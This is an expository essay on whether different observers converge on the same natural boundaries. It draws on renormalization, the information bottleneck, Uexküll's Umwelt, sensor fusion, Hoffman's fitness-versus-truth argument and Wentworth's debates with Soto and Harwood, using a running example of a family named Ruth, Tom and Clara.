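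The criterion is closely related to the *information bottleneck*, a general method for compressing data while keeping whatever is informative about some other variable. The method chooses H to minimize

I(V;H) − β I(H;E)

where β sets how much you are willing to store for each bit of information about E. If β is low, the best summary stores nothing. As β rises past certain values, the summary starts to track one feature, then another.

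In *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) proved that the first feature to appear is the most relevant variable in the physicists' sense, if interactions are short-range and the buffer is wide. For a flat magnet at its critical temperature, that variable is the magnetization. They confirmed the prediction numerically on a cylinder three spins in circumference.

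Correlations weaken with distance much more slowly for some quantities than for others. In a large flat magnet at its critical temperature, as the distance grows from 1 to 100 spins, the correlation between local magnetizations falls to about a third of its initial value, while the correlation between local energies falls to about one ten-thousandth. If an observer can keep only one fact about a block, its magnetization is therefore the most useful one for predicting distant spins.

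So two separate theories, one about compressing data and one about magnets, identify the same variables. But each theory needs an observer to supply something. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) points out that most versions of the renormalization group need someone to say in advance which details count as fine and which as coarse, while the bottleneck needs someone to specify what the summary should be informative about. Gordon and colleagues get the two theories to match by choosing a summary that is informative about the distant environment.

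### Cells, persons and households

The Ising chain has a scale, since its correlations fade over about four spins when K is 1, but it has no boundaries. A boundary requires an abrupt drop in information, and every spin in the chain is related to its neighbours in the same way, so there is no particular place to draw one.

Suppose every human cell in Ruth and Tom's town carries three tags, each of them a random 8-bit number. Everybody in a household has the same household tag in all their cells. Each person also has a person tag, the same in all of that person's cells, and each cell has a tag of its own. How much you can learn about one cell by reading another depends on where the two cells are:

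| Cells you compare | Bits they share | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Two of Tom's | 16 | Household tag and person tag |
| One of Tom's and one of Ruth's | 8 | Household tag |
| One of Tom's and one of a neighbour's | 0 | Nothing |

If the parts of the system are Tom's cells, the natural latent is the household tag and his person tag together. You can read both from any one of his cells, and once you know them, you can't learn anything more about the other cells from that one. The household tag alone wouldn't be enough, because his cells would still share another 8 bits.

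If the parts are Ruth, Tom and Clara, the natural latent is the household tag alone, which accounts for everything they have in common. Tom's person tag isn't part of it, because you could read every cell in Ruth's body without learning Tom's tag.

The renormalization group would move through the same levels. Grouping the cells into persons and keeping only what each person's cells share leaves 16 of the 24 bits. Grouping persons into households in the same way leaves 8, and grouping households into streets leaves none. Tom's person tag matters for any prediction about his body but for none beyond it. Researchers who draw Markov blankets around groups of smaller blankets get a similar nesting.

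Both boundaries are real, because any observer with the cell data could measure the drop from 16 bits to 8 at the edge of Tom's body and from 8 to 0 at the edge of the household. An observer needs the boundary of his body to predict another of Tom's cells, and that of the household to predict a cell in the next bedroom.

The steps also remain under considerable noise. Suppose each cell has a one-in-ten chance of miscopying each bit of its shared tags. Two of Tom's cells share about 5.1 bits, and one of Tom's cells and one of Ruth's share about 2.6. The numbers are smaller, but the drops are in the same places. One cell no longer determines the shared tags reliably, but a majority vote among a hundred cells would.

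The order of the steps also matters. If an observer pools all the household's cells and treats each cell as a separate part, there is no natural latent. A latent would have to include Tom's person tag to account for what his cells share, but that tag cannot be recovered from Ruth's cells. The observer can find the household by first grouping the cells into persons, or by taking one cell from each person, but both methods require knowing where the bodies are.

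The example is clean because I built it that way... 

Real households are messier, since a child might alternate between two homes or a lodger might share only the kitchen. Where information fades gradually, observers could reasonably draw the boundary in different places.

### Fine detail and long reach

An observer can register detail finer than the distance over which it predicts. If a learner could read every tag in every cell but had to predict only what happens in the next bedroom, it would need only the household tag. So molecular data wouldn't by itself push a superhuman learner towards molecular boundaries. That would depend much more on whether its predictions stopped at molecules or extended to bodies and towns.

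An observer who can't see the fine detail has less choice. *The renormalisation group via statistical inference* (Bény and Osborne, 2015) derives the renormalization group from the limits of an observer's instruments. Theories that differ only in ways the instruments can't detect belong to the same class, and the observer can at most find the right class.

Suppose Clara moves around her bedroom while somebody follows her with a tracker whose errors are ten times as large as her movements. If the errors and movements both follow bell curves, Bény and Osborne's formula implies that the observer needs about 100 times as many readings as somebody with a perfect tracker to detect a small shift in her average position. Detecting a small change in how widely she moves takes about 10,000 times as many, and detecting a slight lopsidedness in her movements about a million times as many, so in practice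 the observer learns little beyond where she usually is.

*Informational and algebraic renormalization group* (Mori and Nagasawa, 2026) describes the same loss in quantum systems, where states that can be told apart at fine scales can become indistinguishable at large ones. This is why translation between scales tends to work in only one direction. Somebody who knew only the household tag could never work out Tom's person tag.

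### Do larger things really exist?

David Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, argues against the view that only the smallest things are real and that bodies and households are convenient fictions. His example is a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres across. Describing it as atoms takes about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers, while describing it as a fluid takes a few smooth functions, such as its density and temperature at each point.

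Wallace, a philosopher of physics, borrows Daniel Dennett's idea that a large-scale object is a pattern in smaller things, and that it is real if theories that include it explain and predict well. Fluids pass that test. Physicists talk about fluids at large scales and atoms at small ones, and seldom about both at once.

If fluids were fictions because they depend on atoms, atoms would be fictions too, because they depend on quantum fields. The best current theory of those fields is itself an approximation to something deeper. Someone who accepts only the bottom level as real must therefore reject everything that anybody has ever observed.

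In the clearest derivations Wallace knows, a fluid corresponds to the slowest-varying waves in how its atoms are distributed, so he also warns against thinking of it as simply a collection of atoms. Larger units don't have to be containers for smaller ones. A learner that reduced molecular data to a coarser description might therefore find useful large-scale patterns without finding anything shaped like a body.

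### The objection that physics is a patchwork

Some critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis draw a more sceptical conclusion from the same physics. They argue that coarse-graining always involves choices that the world doesn't determine. For example, to calculate the entropy of a gas by counting its possible states, you first have to divide a continuous range of positions and velocities into cells, and classical physics doesn't specify their size. The renormalization group also requires choices about how to form blocks, where to stop and which interactions to neglect. Mori and Nagasawa remark that renormalization schemes differ widely, though they are not making this objection.

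The critics add that theories at different scales often don't merge smoothly. Sunlight reflecting off the inside of a coffee cup makes a bright curve on the coffee. A theory that treats light as rays correctly predicts where the curve is, but also predicts that it is infinitely bright. A theory that treats light as waves predicts a finite brightness and a pattern of fine fringes. As the wavelength gets shorter, the fringes get narrower and the peak gets brighter, but the wave theory doesn't turn into the ray theory at any wavelength. Physicists call this a *singular limit*.

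Theories of gravity have a similar problem. In Newton's physics, all observers share a single present moment, but in general relativity they don't for any finite speed of light, however large. If the speed goes to infinity, the single geometry of spacetime splits into two separate structures, one for time and one for space.

On this account, physics is a patchwork of theories, each with its own objects and causes, and nothing guarantees that concepts learned in one theory will carry over to another. The critics separately argue that today's AI models resemble one another because they learn from data that people produced.

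### How much choice is left

The example of entropy proves less than it seems to, because for a fixed number of molecules, using smaller cells adds the same amount to the entropy of every state and leaves the differences that matter to an engineer unchanged. The choice of variables matters more. If you remove the partition between two different gases, the entropy rises, but an observer who can't tell the gases apart will record no change. Each observer's figure is correct for the experiments that observer can do.

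Universality limits the choices further. Greenspan and colleagues point out that many different notions of scale lead to the same large-scale theory, and describe the method as "quite forgiving in practice". But the choice can still matter. Removing every second spin works perfectly on a chain, but the same approach on a flat grid produces a theory in which distant spins interact directly. An observer would have a reason to abandon this approach, because the theory would get more complicated with each round.

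The critics reply that universality holds across different materials but not across arbitrary ways of coarse-graining them. They are right, but the natural abstraction hypothesis only requires agreement among observers who are good at prediction. Once those observers have settled on a distance, the information criterion gives them a common test. They can't avoid choosing a distance by keeping all the detail, because most of it soon stops being useful for prediction, as with the gas in a closed box.

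Singular limits are harder to dismiss, but they count more against a single scale-free inventory than against the idea that each scale has its own boundaries. They also don't show that translation is impossible. A physicist who knows only the wave theory can still calculate where the bright curve in the cup will be. Wallace similarly argues that, because physicists have already derived much of fluid dynamics from the behaviour of atoms, it would be strange if the two theories described unconnected worlds. Wentworth's "global ontology" could still be a list in which every concept comes with the scales at which it is useful, much as the three tags do.

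Physics can't settle whether persons and households are as well separated from the levels below them as fluids are. Greenspan and colleagues caution that only some systems have a small set of large-scale variables that shields their behaviour from small-scale details. Physicists can prove this for certain idealized materials and check it by measurement in others, but nobody has a comparable proof for a person.

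Woodward's *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023), a set of comments on the philosopher Robert Batterman's work, offers a way to test individual cases. Small-scale details are *conditionally irrelevant* to an outcome if changing them makes no difference to it while the large-scale variables are held fixed. Woodward treats this irrelevance as a matter of degree, and it depends on the outcome in question. The equations for a flowing liquid need only a few numbers that reflect small-scale details, such as the liquid's viscosity. The classical theory of gases explains a great deal, but it wrongly predicts how much heat is needed to warm some gases, and correcting it takes quantum mechanics.

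The bank's credit file on Tom would pass this test in most months. If you knew his income and payment record, further facts about his cells wouldn't change your forecast of whether he will pay. But a mutation in one cell, which the bank would miss, could start a cancer that stops him from working, and repayment would then depend on a molecular change. Larger structures also affect smaller ones. Woodward notes that a tumour's growth depends partly on the stiffness of the tissue around it, which a biologist who looked only at Tom's genes would miss.

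## The case that sensors decide which boundaries appear

A gene sequencer can't measure how stiff the tissue around a tumour is, however finely it reads the genes. According to the third view of boundaries, such limits on what an observer can sense matter more than scale. An observer can only draw a boundary between things that affect its sensors differently, so two observers working at the same scale could still divide the world differently. This view comes from biology and is much older than modern AI.

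### The tick's three signals

The German-Estonian biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as an animal's own senses and actions present it. His best-known example, in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), is the tick. A female tick is blind and deaf. After mating, she climbs to the tip of a twig and waits there for a mammal to pass. Three signals then lead her to a meal:

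1. The smell of butyric acid, which comes from the skin glands of all mammals, makes her let go and fall.
2. The bump of landing on hair makes her run about.
3. The warmth of a bare patch of skin makes her bore in and drink.

Each action changes what the tick senses next. The bump of landing replaces the smell, and running about brings her to warm skin. Uexküll called this loop a *functional cycle*, and he counted both what an animal perceives and what it does as parts of its Umwelt.

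If Clara and a dog walk under the twig, the tick can't tell that one of them is a child. According to an older translation of the same book, *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, experiments with artificial membranes showed that a tick will drink any fluid of the right temperature. The tick and Clara's parents therefore respond to the same surface, her skin, but only her parents treat what is inside it as one person.

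Sensors can affect how many things an observer finds. If you hold the two points of a compass just over a centimetre apart on the nape of somebody's neck, the person feels two points. If you then move the compass down the back at the same spacing, the points seem to get closer together until the person feels only one.

Uexküll went further and denied that all living things share a single world, or even a single space and time. That claim fits badly with his own method. He describes an animal's environment as a piece cut out of its surroundings, and he can describe the tick's piece only because people can also detect butyric acid and warmth. Different animals therefore seem to sense different parts of the same world.

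### What reaches a frog's brain

Uexküll inferred the tick's world largely from its behaviour. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, measured the signals on their way to the brain. They recorded from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve while they moved small objects around the inside of an aluminium hemisphere in front of its eye, using a magnet on the outside. They found four main types of fibre:

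- contrast detectors, which respond to a sharp edge, whether it is moving or has stopped;
- convexity detectors, which respond to a small, dark object with a curved edge;
- moving-edge detectors, which respond to an edge only while it moves;
- dimming detectors, which respond when the light drops.

The convexity detectors were the most surprising. These fibres didn't respond when Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, but they responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph. When the object was fixed to the photograph and the two moved together, the response disappeared. The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

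A frog will starve among food that doesn't move, but it will leap at a dangled scrap of meat. Its contrast detectors keep responding to an edge that has stopped, so its brain probably receives some sign of a still fly, but the frog doesn't treat the fly as food. The frog's behaviour therefore depends on both its sensors and what it does with their signals.

The four types of fibre end in four layers of the brain, each with its own map of the retina, and the maps line up. Lettvin and colleagues suggested that the frog could use these maps to find an object, because if the four signals stay nearly the same across a patch and change at its edge, the patch is probably a single thing.

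### A person as a breathing reflector

Some sleep monitors find people in a similar way, using a small radar. Suppose Ruth and Tom have one beside their bed that works at 60 gigahertz, where radio waves are 5 millimetres long. It measures how long each echo takes to return and sorts the echoes by distance. If its signal covers a 4-gigahertz range of frequencies, it can separate objects about 4 centimetres apart in distance:

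c / 2B = (3 × 10⁸) / (2 × 4 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.04 metres

where c is the speed of light and B is the range of frequencies.

The wardrobe, the wall and Tom all reflect the radar signal. To find Tom, the software subtracts whatever stays the same from one moment to the next, which removes the wardrobe and the wall. Tom remains because his chest moves by several millimetres with each breath. A movement of 1 millimetre towards the radar shortens the echo's round trip by 2 millimetres, or 40% of a wavelength, which the radar can easily detect. The software therefore identifies a person by an echo that shifts back and forth about 12 to 20 times a minute.

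These waves pass fairly well through bedclothes, so the radar may locate Tom's skin better than a camera that sees only the duvet. But it misses Clara's teddy bear, and it could mistake a gently swaying curtain for a sleeper.

A radar with one antenna can also miscount sleepers. If Ruth and Tom lie at the same distance from it, their echoes merge. If Tom takes 12 breaths a minute and Ruth takes 15, the software can separate the two rhythms after about 20 seconds. If they breathe in step, the software detects only one sleeper. More antennas would solve the problem by showing that the echoes come from different directions.

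### How much two sensors share

Despite these mistakes, the radar and a camera would usually agree about who is in the room. Mutual information shows when to expect this. Suppose a thermal sensor records whether something is warm, a camera records whether it has the outline of a person, and each gives a yes half the time. If they agree with probability p, they share this many bits:

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

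Independent readings share no information, and readings that agree 90% of the time share 0.53 bits. The camera's reading would give just as much information about the boundary between warm and cold if the two readings *disagreed* 90% of the time, because you could reverse one of them.

The same two sensors can detect different boundaries on one object and nearly the same boundary on another. On Ruth's mug, the camera detects a painted stripe while the thermal sensor detects the level of the hot tea inside, and neither boundary helps predict the other. On Ruth, the edge of the warm region nearly coincides with the edge of the visible shape. Since the sensors are the same in both cases, the difference must come from the objects. A living body keeps itself warm, holds its shape, breathes and moves as a unit. Because these properties occur together, sensors that detect different ones tend to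 find the same boundary.

Combining sensors can make an underlying cause easier to find than either sensor's reading alone suggests. Suppose a person is present half the time, and two sensors are each independently wrong about this 5.3% of the time. The sensors then agree 90% of the time. Each reading gives 0.53 bits of information about the other, but 0.70 bits about whether somebody is there. Adding a radar with the same rate of independent errors and taking a majority vote gives a wrong answer less than 1% of the time. Three photographs from one camera might be much less accurate, because a mannequin would cause the same error in all of them.

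Agreement between different sensors is good evidence for natural abstractions, but that agreement depends on what the world contains. In a shop full of mannequins, a human outline is a poor guide to warmth. A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. If two independent sensors each give a yes one time in ten, they agree 82% of the time even though they share no information.

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) apply Uexküll's idea to brains and neural networks. They expect observers to agree only where their senses, needs and surroundings overlap. They accept, though, that echolocation, vision, touch and whiskers can all reveal solid objects that block the way. Bees and people have less in common when they look at flowers, because bees see ultraviolet patterns that people can't.

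### Does evolution favour fitness over truth?

The senses described so far are selective but respond to real differences. In *Objects of consciousness*, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and the mathematician Chetan Prakash make a much stronger claim. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where a blue rectangular icon doesn't mean the file itself is blue and rectangular. Something in the world makes you see a lion, but they think it almost certainly doesn't resemble one. Bodies and persons would then be icons too, and a mind with different needs would have little reason to use them.

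Their main theoretical support is a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017). An organism has to choose between options that it knows only through its sensory signals. Each signal could come from several states of the world, and each state has a fitness value. The theorem compares two strategies:

- **Truth:** find the most probable state behind each signal, then choose the signal whose most probable state has the highest fitness.
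- **Fitness-only:** average the fitness of all the states that could be behind each signal, weighted by their probability, then choose the signal with the highest average.

Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and two signals:

| Food | Share of all food | Chance of signal 1 | Chance of signal 2 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
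| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Signal 1 most probably means food B and signal 2 most probably means food C. The Truth strategy therefore picks signal 1, because B is slightly better than C. But the averages are:

- Signal 1: (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 13 = 5
- Signal 2: (3 × 20 + 3 × 4 + 9 × 3) / 15 = 6.6

The Fitness-only strategy picks signal 2, which has a one-in-five chance of being the excellent food A. In this environment, the Truth strategy makes the worse choice every time and dies out.

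The theorem generalizes this to all possible fitness values and prior probabilities. With |X| possible signals, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1). This lower bound is a third for four signals and 98% for a hundred. The proof assumes that fitness has no particular relationship to how common each state is, and that the organism knows its fitness function, the prior probabilities and how its senses respond to the world.

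These assumptions make the theorem much weaker than its name suggests. Both organisms have the same senses and start from the same probabilities about the world. The Fitness-only organism uses all of those probabilities, while the other keeps only the best guess. The theorem therefore shows that you shouldn't act as if your best guess were certain, but it doesn't show that evolution would give the two organisms different senses or that they would perceive different boundaries.

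Other simulations by Hoffman's group do compare different senses. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues explain the idea with a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty water. If the frog can distinguish only a few levels of salt, it does best to put very salty and very fresh pools in the same category, because both kill the eggs. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez calculates the benefit in a similar case, where bananas are best when neither green nor black. With four categories, the best system that keeps colours in order scores an average of 0.48, while one that groups colours by usefulness scores 0.67.

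Berke and colleagues object that animals use the same senses for many purposes. The frog, for example, might also eat larvae that live only in fresh water, and would then need to tell the two kinds of bad pool apart. They simulated creatures that saw eleven quantities of a resource in two colours and had to use the same colours for every task. A colour scheme that preserved the order of the quantities came to dominate in 8% of simulations with one task, most simulations with 200 tasks, and 97% of simulations with 2,000 tasks.

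Martínez adds that Hoffman's argument works only when a single cue is enough to determine what an animal should do. If the animal has to combine information from several senses, no single sense can determine what is useful, so it is better for each to track facts about the world. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) similarly uses bees and bats to argue that animals need an accurate model of space to move around in it.

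These objections are convincing, but they don't establish that animals perceive the world's natural boundaries. In the simulations by Berke and colleagues, a colour scheme counts as accurate if it splits an ordered list once, and the best place for the split still depends on the tasks. In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva draws the more modest conclusion that selection preserves exactly the distinctions an animal's tasks require. An observer would then perceive persons if enough of its tasks depended on telling them apart.

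Fields, Hoffman and colleagues also point out, in *Eigenforms, Interfaces and Holographic Encoding*, that a theorist can move the line between an agent and its world without changing how the whole system behaves. That is true, but some lines let far more through than others. Drawing Clara's boundary through the middle of her chest would not affect her, but it would greatly increase Critch's measure of infiltration.

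### Soto's question to Wentworth

Sensors also pose a problem for Wentworth's argument about gases. In a 2024 conversation, Martín Soto, another alignment researcher, suggested that pressure is a useful summary only because people care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about the position of a single molecule would learn nothing about it from the pressure.

Wentworth replied that you can't freely choose which large-scale facts to track. Your observations determine what you can distinguish, and because they are never perfectly precise, they leave you with pressure, temperature and volume as the summary. Your only choice is whether to discard more information. Even if you want to predict where a molecule will be much later, chaos prevents you from doing better than this summary allows.

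Soto then restated the point using a set S of all the distinctions that an observer's sensors let it track. A natural abstraction is a good summary of S, so an observer with different sensors would have a different S, and possibly different natural abstractions. Wentworth agreed.

This concession matters little for a closed box of gas, where no realistic sensor helps for long. It matters more for a mug of tea or a sleeping person, where the differences last for minutes or hours and an observer could detect some and miss others.

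Soto asked why this didn't undermine Wentworth's hope of finding familiar concepts inside an AI. Wentworth compared the AI's situation to a game whose winning conditions you learn only near the end. Until then, it makes sense to gather information and build tools that would help with almost any goal. He expects agents that succeed in such situations to be able to pick up nearly any natural abstraction when they need it. If an AI developed a goal involving "molecular squiggles", people could probably understand that concept once they paid attention to it.

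Soto put the reply in terms of sensors. People can't see infrared light, but they can build a thermal camera, which adds new distinctions to the set S. Two capable agents that keep adding instruments should end up with similar sets, even if they started with very different senses. Soto thought this was reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments.

### When instruments close the gap

Uexküll noted that people extend their senses with telescopes, microphones and radio devices, which he called "perception tools". But an instrument can detect only information that still exists somewhere within its reach, so no instrument can recover the past path of a gas molecule.

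An observer also needs a reason to build the instrument. If heat were independent of everything visible, the images from ordinary cameras would carry no information about it, and a learner with only those cameras would never suspect that it existed. But heat has visible effects, such as melting butter. In 1800, the astronomer William Herschel split sunlight with a prism and put a thermometer just beyond the red end of the spectrum, where he could see no light. The thermometer's reading rose, so he discovered infrared radiation through an effect he could see.

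Finally, the observer has to be able to get the instrument. Ruth and Tom's bank could buy a thermal camera, but a credit model that trains on a fixed table of payments can't add a column to it, however intelligent it is. The same is true of a model limited to a fixed set of molecular data. Wentworth's reply therefore works best for agents that can run experiments and choose their own sensors, and is much less reassuring about a powerful predictor that can't.

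Bosch and colleagues doubt that extra capability would remove the differences between observers. They think a bee with a larger brain and more data still wouldn't represent the world as people do, because it would still have a bee's body and needs. That seems right about an ordinary bee, but it is much less clear for a bee that could build cameras and read books.

### From access to default use

A new sensor can add to the boundaries an observer is able to represent without changing which ones she uses by default. People have had microscopes for more than three centuries, and Ruth knows that Clara is made of cells, but she still sets the table for three people.

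A new sensor can change an observer's habits when it helps with the task. In a smoke-filled house, a firefighter with a thermal camera looks for warm shapes against a cooler background. Once outside, the firefighter goes back to ordinary vision, although the camera still works.

The same could happen to a superhuman learner that began with molecular data. Cameras would allow it to find Clara, but it would have reason to treat her as a unit only if doing so improved its predictions or reduced the computation they required. The amount of processing matters even in biological vision. Bosch and colleagues note that a brain that processed the whole visual field as sharply as its centre would have to be about ten times larger. They also predict that an AI model that combined every animal's Umwelt would need some way to select what was relevant at the time.

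Wentworth expects a capable AI to track the most broadly useful abstractions already, probably including most general properties of humans. He doesn't extend this to the properties of specific humans, which matter more locally. An AI could therefore know a lot about people in general without keeping track of a specific person like Clara, but davidad's plan to protect the boundaries around people would require it to track her.

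## The case that goals decide which boundaries are drawn

An AI whose job was to protect a child, Clara, would fail if it lost sight of her. An AI that used the same cameras to forecast the town's electricity demand could detect her equally well but would never need to treat her as a separate unit. According to the fourth view of boundaries, this difference in goals matters most, and two observers with the same sensors, working at the same scale, will still divide the world differently if their goals differ.

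### Choosing what a summary is for

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, gave this idea a mathematical form. Older theories of compression required an engineer to specify in advance which errors in the compressed version mattered. Tishby and colleagues pointed out that an arbitrary choice of errors is really an arbitrary choice of features. They replaced it with a second variable, Y, and defined the relevant part of the data X as whatever helps to predict Y. The best summary T minimizes the same expression as for the magnets, with Y in place of the distant environment:

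I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

β still sets the weight given to each bit of information about the target Y, but here Y can be any target that shares information with the data.

Speech is one of Tishby and colleagues' examples, because the target could be either the words or the identity of the speaker. Suppose Ruth or Tom rings the bank's automated line and answers "yes" or "no", so that there are four equally likely recordings. The menu system needs the word, while the security check needs the speaker. A lower score is better:

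| What the summary keeps | Score if the target is the word | Score if the target is the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The word | 1 − β | 1 |
| The speaker | 1 | 1 − β |
| Both | 2 − β | 2 − β |

If β is greater than 1, the menu system should keep only the word, and the security check should keep only the speaker. Keeping both is one bit worse, however large β is. The two summaries come from the same recordings but share no information, since the word doesn't help you guess who said it.

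Tishby and colleagues also worked out which items belong together. The probability of putting item x into group t is proportional to

p(t) · exp(−β D)

where D measures how much the predictions about Y that you would make from x differ from those you would make from t. Two recordings therefore end up in the same group if they lead to the same predictions about the target. Once somebody has chosen the target and β, the statistics of the recordings determine how good each grouping is. Two banks that wanted the same thing from the same calls would have good reason to sort them in the same way.

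### A board with two scoring rules

Alfred Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that when minds converge on the same abstractions, they do so almost entirely because the minds are similar. He says they would need similar sensors and experiences, since an agent with a black-and-white camera won't develop a concept of blue, and somebody who has never come across a laptop won't have a concept of one. They would also need similar memory limits and goals.

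He illustrates the last two with a game on a board of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white. An agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the agent gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. The board then resets to a random pattern.

An agent with plenty of memory could store a separate instruction for each pixel and colour, 72 in all. An agent whose training penalized long programs would probably learn four rules instead, one for each colour in each half, so only this agent would have a use for the concept of a half.

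Harwood then imagines two agents that are identical except for their scoring rules. Agent A follows the rule above. Agent B gets a point for every black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square and every white pixel in the rim around it. Harwood expects A to learn the halves and B to learn the square and the rim. The two divisions cut the board into four regions:

| Region | Pixels | Colour that scores for A | Colour that scores for B |
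|---|---|---|---|
| Top half, inner square | 8 | Black | Black |
| Top half, rim | 10 | Black | White |
| Bottom half, inner square | 8 | White | Black |
| Bottom half, rim | 10 | White | White |

The inner square has 8 pixels in each half, and the rim has 10 in each half. A pixel chosen at random therefore has a 50% chance of being in the top half, even if you know whether it is in the inner square or the rim, so the mutual information between the two divisions is zero. A board that is perfect for A scores only 18 out of 36 points for B, the same as a random board would on average.

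This example isolates the effect of goals because A and B have the same sensors, scale, memory and surroundings. But its world is unusual. The starting colours are random, so no pixel gives any information about another, and there is no natural latent to find. The scoring rules provide the only reason to group the pixels.

Suppose instead that hidden wires linked all 18 pixels in each half, so that each half was always a single colour. B would still want a black square and a white rim, but it could no longer get them. A white half would earn it 10 points and a black half 8, so its best score would be 20, with the whole board white. To play well, B would now need to know about the halves, which it had no use for before. The goal determines which groups are useful only to the extent that the pixels can vary separately.

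### Why a broad goal might need the same concepts

Wentworth replied under Harwood's post that minds have to share most of their environment to converge, but needn't share constraints or goals. He called a failure to converge across different goals "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. But he added that the goals have to reward fairly general abilities and the agents have to acquire them, a condition that flipping 36 pixels doesn't meet.

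As in his conversation with Soto, he expects a fully general agent to be able to use nearly all the natural abstractions. A narrower agent would use a subset, and two narrow agents with similar goals would tend to use similar subsets. If he is right, even narrow agents should draw their concepts from the same discrete list, and those concepts shouldn't shade continuously into one another.

Harwood asked about an agent that cares only about the exact positions of particular atoms. Wentworth agreed that even this agent would use natural abstractions to pursue its goal. It could in principle do without them, but it might need to simulate the world at the quantum level or learn from exponentially more data. He thinks reasoning has to use natural abstractions to be both efficient and correct. Another commenter suggested that the world has a small number of "levers" that control what happens in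 the long run, so agents with very different long-term goals would all want to understand them.

This is a good answer for agents with wide ambitions. An agent that wanted one carbon atom from Clara's left hand to be in Paris next Tuesday would benefit from learning about Clara, trains and school terms. The answer is much weaker for a system that is superhuman at one task. A credit model could predict repayment better than any banker and still have only one goal, and under Wentworth's reply, it could use whatever subset of concepts suits that goal.

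The reply also needs a definition of general ability that doesn't mention natural abstractions. If a mind counted as general only when it could use all of them, no failure to converge could ever count against the hypothesis. Harwood similarly complained that whenever he pointed out that many systems don't converge, people agreed but didn't treat it as evidence. Researchers could avoid the problem by measuring general ability as success on a list of varied tasks fixed in advance.

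### When another agent's goal becomes part of the world

A third commenter thought the pixel game showed almost the opposite of what Harwood wanted it to show. If the two agents play on the same board, A has to predict what B will do, so A has a reason to learn about the square and the rim.

In the table, A and B want different colours in 10 of the 18 pixels in the top half and 8 of the 18 in the bottom half, and B will undo A's work in those pixels. If A knows only the halves, its predictions of whether B will flip a given pixel back are little better than chance, but if it also knows about the rim, it can predict every one of these flips.

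The commenter concluded that whether a division is natural depends on what you count as part of nature. Neither division is natural if nature is only the board, but both are if it includes the players. Similarly, Ruth and Tom would never have thought of themselves as a single borrower, but their bank treats them as one, so they have to know about that boundary to predict what will happen if Tom stops paying.

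Harwood had anticipated part of this with the example of honeybees, which dance to indicate where food is. People learned what the dances mean after years of study, but he thinks they converged on the bees' abstractions only because they set out to understand bees. The commenter accepted that this kind of convergence is rather trivial, and also distinguished distance, which almost any mind would need to represent, from the metre, which is one culture's way of measuring it.

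Shared boards therefore expand what agents can represent more than they change what agents prioritize. A would learn about the rim as a fact about B, but would still sort its own pixels into top and bottom.

### Which obstacles people notice

Experiments on people come closer to a fair test, because researchers can change a person's task without changing their eyes or the scene. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked volunteers to steer a blue circle through mazes on a screen. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with seven blue obstacles and a fixed cross of walls in the middle. The volunteers could see the whole maze, but Ho and colleagues predicted that they would plan with a simplified map that left out some obstacles.

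Their model gives each possible map c a value:

value of c = U(plan made with c) − number of obstacles in c

U is how well the plan works in the real maze. Each step lowers a map's value by one point, and so does each obstacle on the map. If forgetting a wall would send you on a six-step detour, including it raises the value by five points, six for the steps saved minus one for the wall. Including a wall in a corner you would never enter just lowers the value by a point. Seven obstacles allow 128 maps, and Ho and colleagues calculated the value of every one.

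In the first experiment, 161 people navigated twelve mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers divided the 84 obstacles into those the model would probably include and those it would probably leave out. This division had a correlation of 0.52 with a similar division based on people's ratings. Later mazes included obstacles that were far from the best route but affected which route was best. The model helped predict whether people remembered where these obstacles had been. It also helped predict which obstacles people would uncover when they had to use the mouse to see each one. Across all the planning experiments, the researchers analysed data from 825 people.

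Two control experiments are relevant to goals. In one, new volunteers saw the same patterns for the same length of time as the planners had, but their task was to press a key if a red dot appeared. In the other, people followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a route that an earlier volunteer had planned. These two groups' memories did not fully account for what the planners remembered, and the model still explained some of the difference. So people with similar eyes, looking at the same picture for the same length of time, remembered different parts of it because they were doing different things.

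But the obstacles were solid blue shapes, so nobody had to decide where one stopped and the next began. The goal affected which objects people kept in mind without moving their edges. This result fits Harwood's view no better than it fits Wentworth's idea that different minds use different subsets of the same list. The scenes were also simple. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) has since extended the model to driving, where a driver who thinks only about the car ahead might overtake into the path of another car.

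Other things besides goals also affected which obstacles people were aware of. In the first experiment, an obstacle's distance from the route a person took was a more important predictor of awareness than the model was. Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed some of the data and ran a new eye-tracking experiment in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*. They found that people who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, even after allowing for how useful each obstacle was. People also came closer to the ideal map when the useful obstacles were all on one side of their visual field. Attention works rather like a spotlight, and people also notice irrelevant things near what they are attending to.

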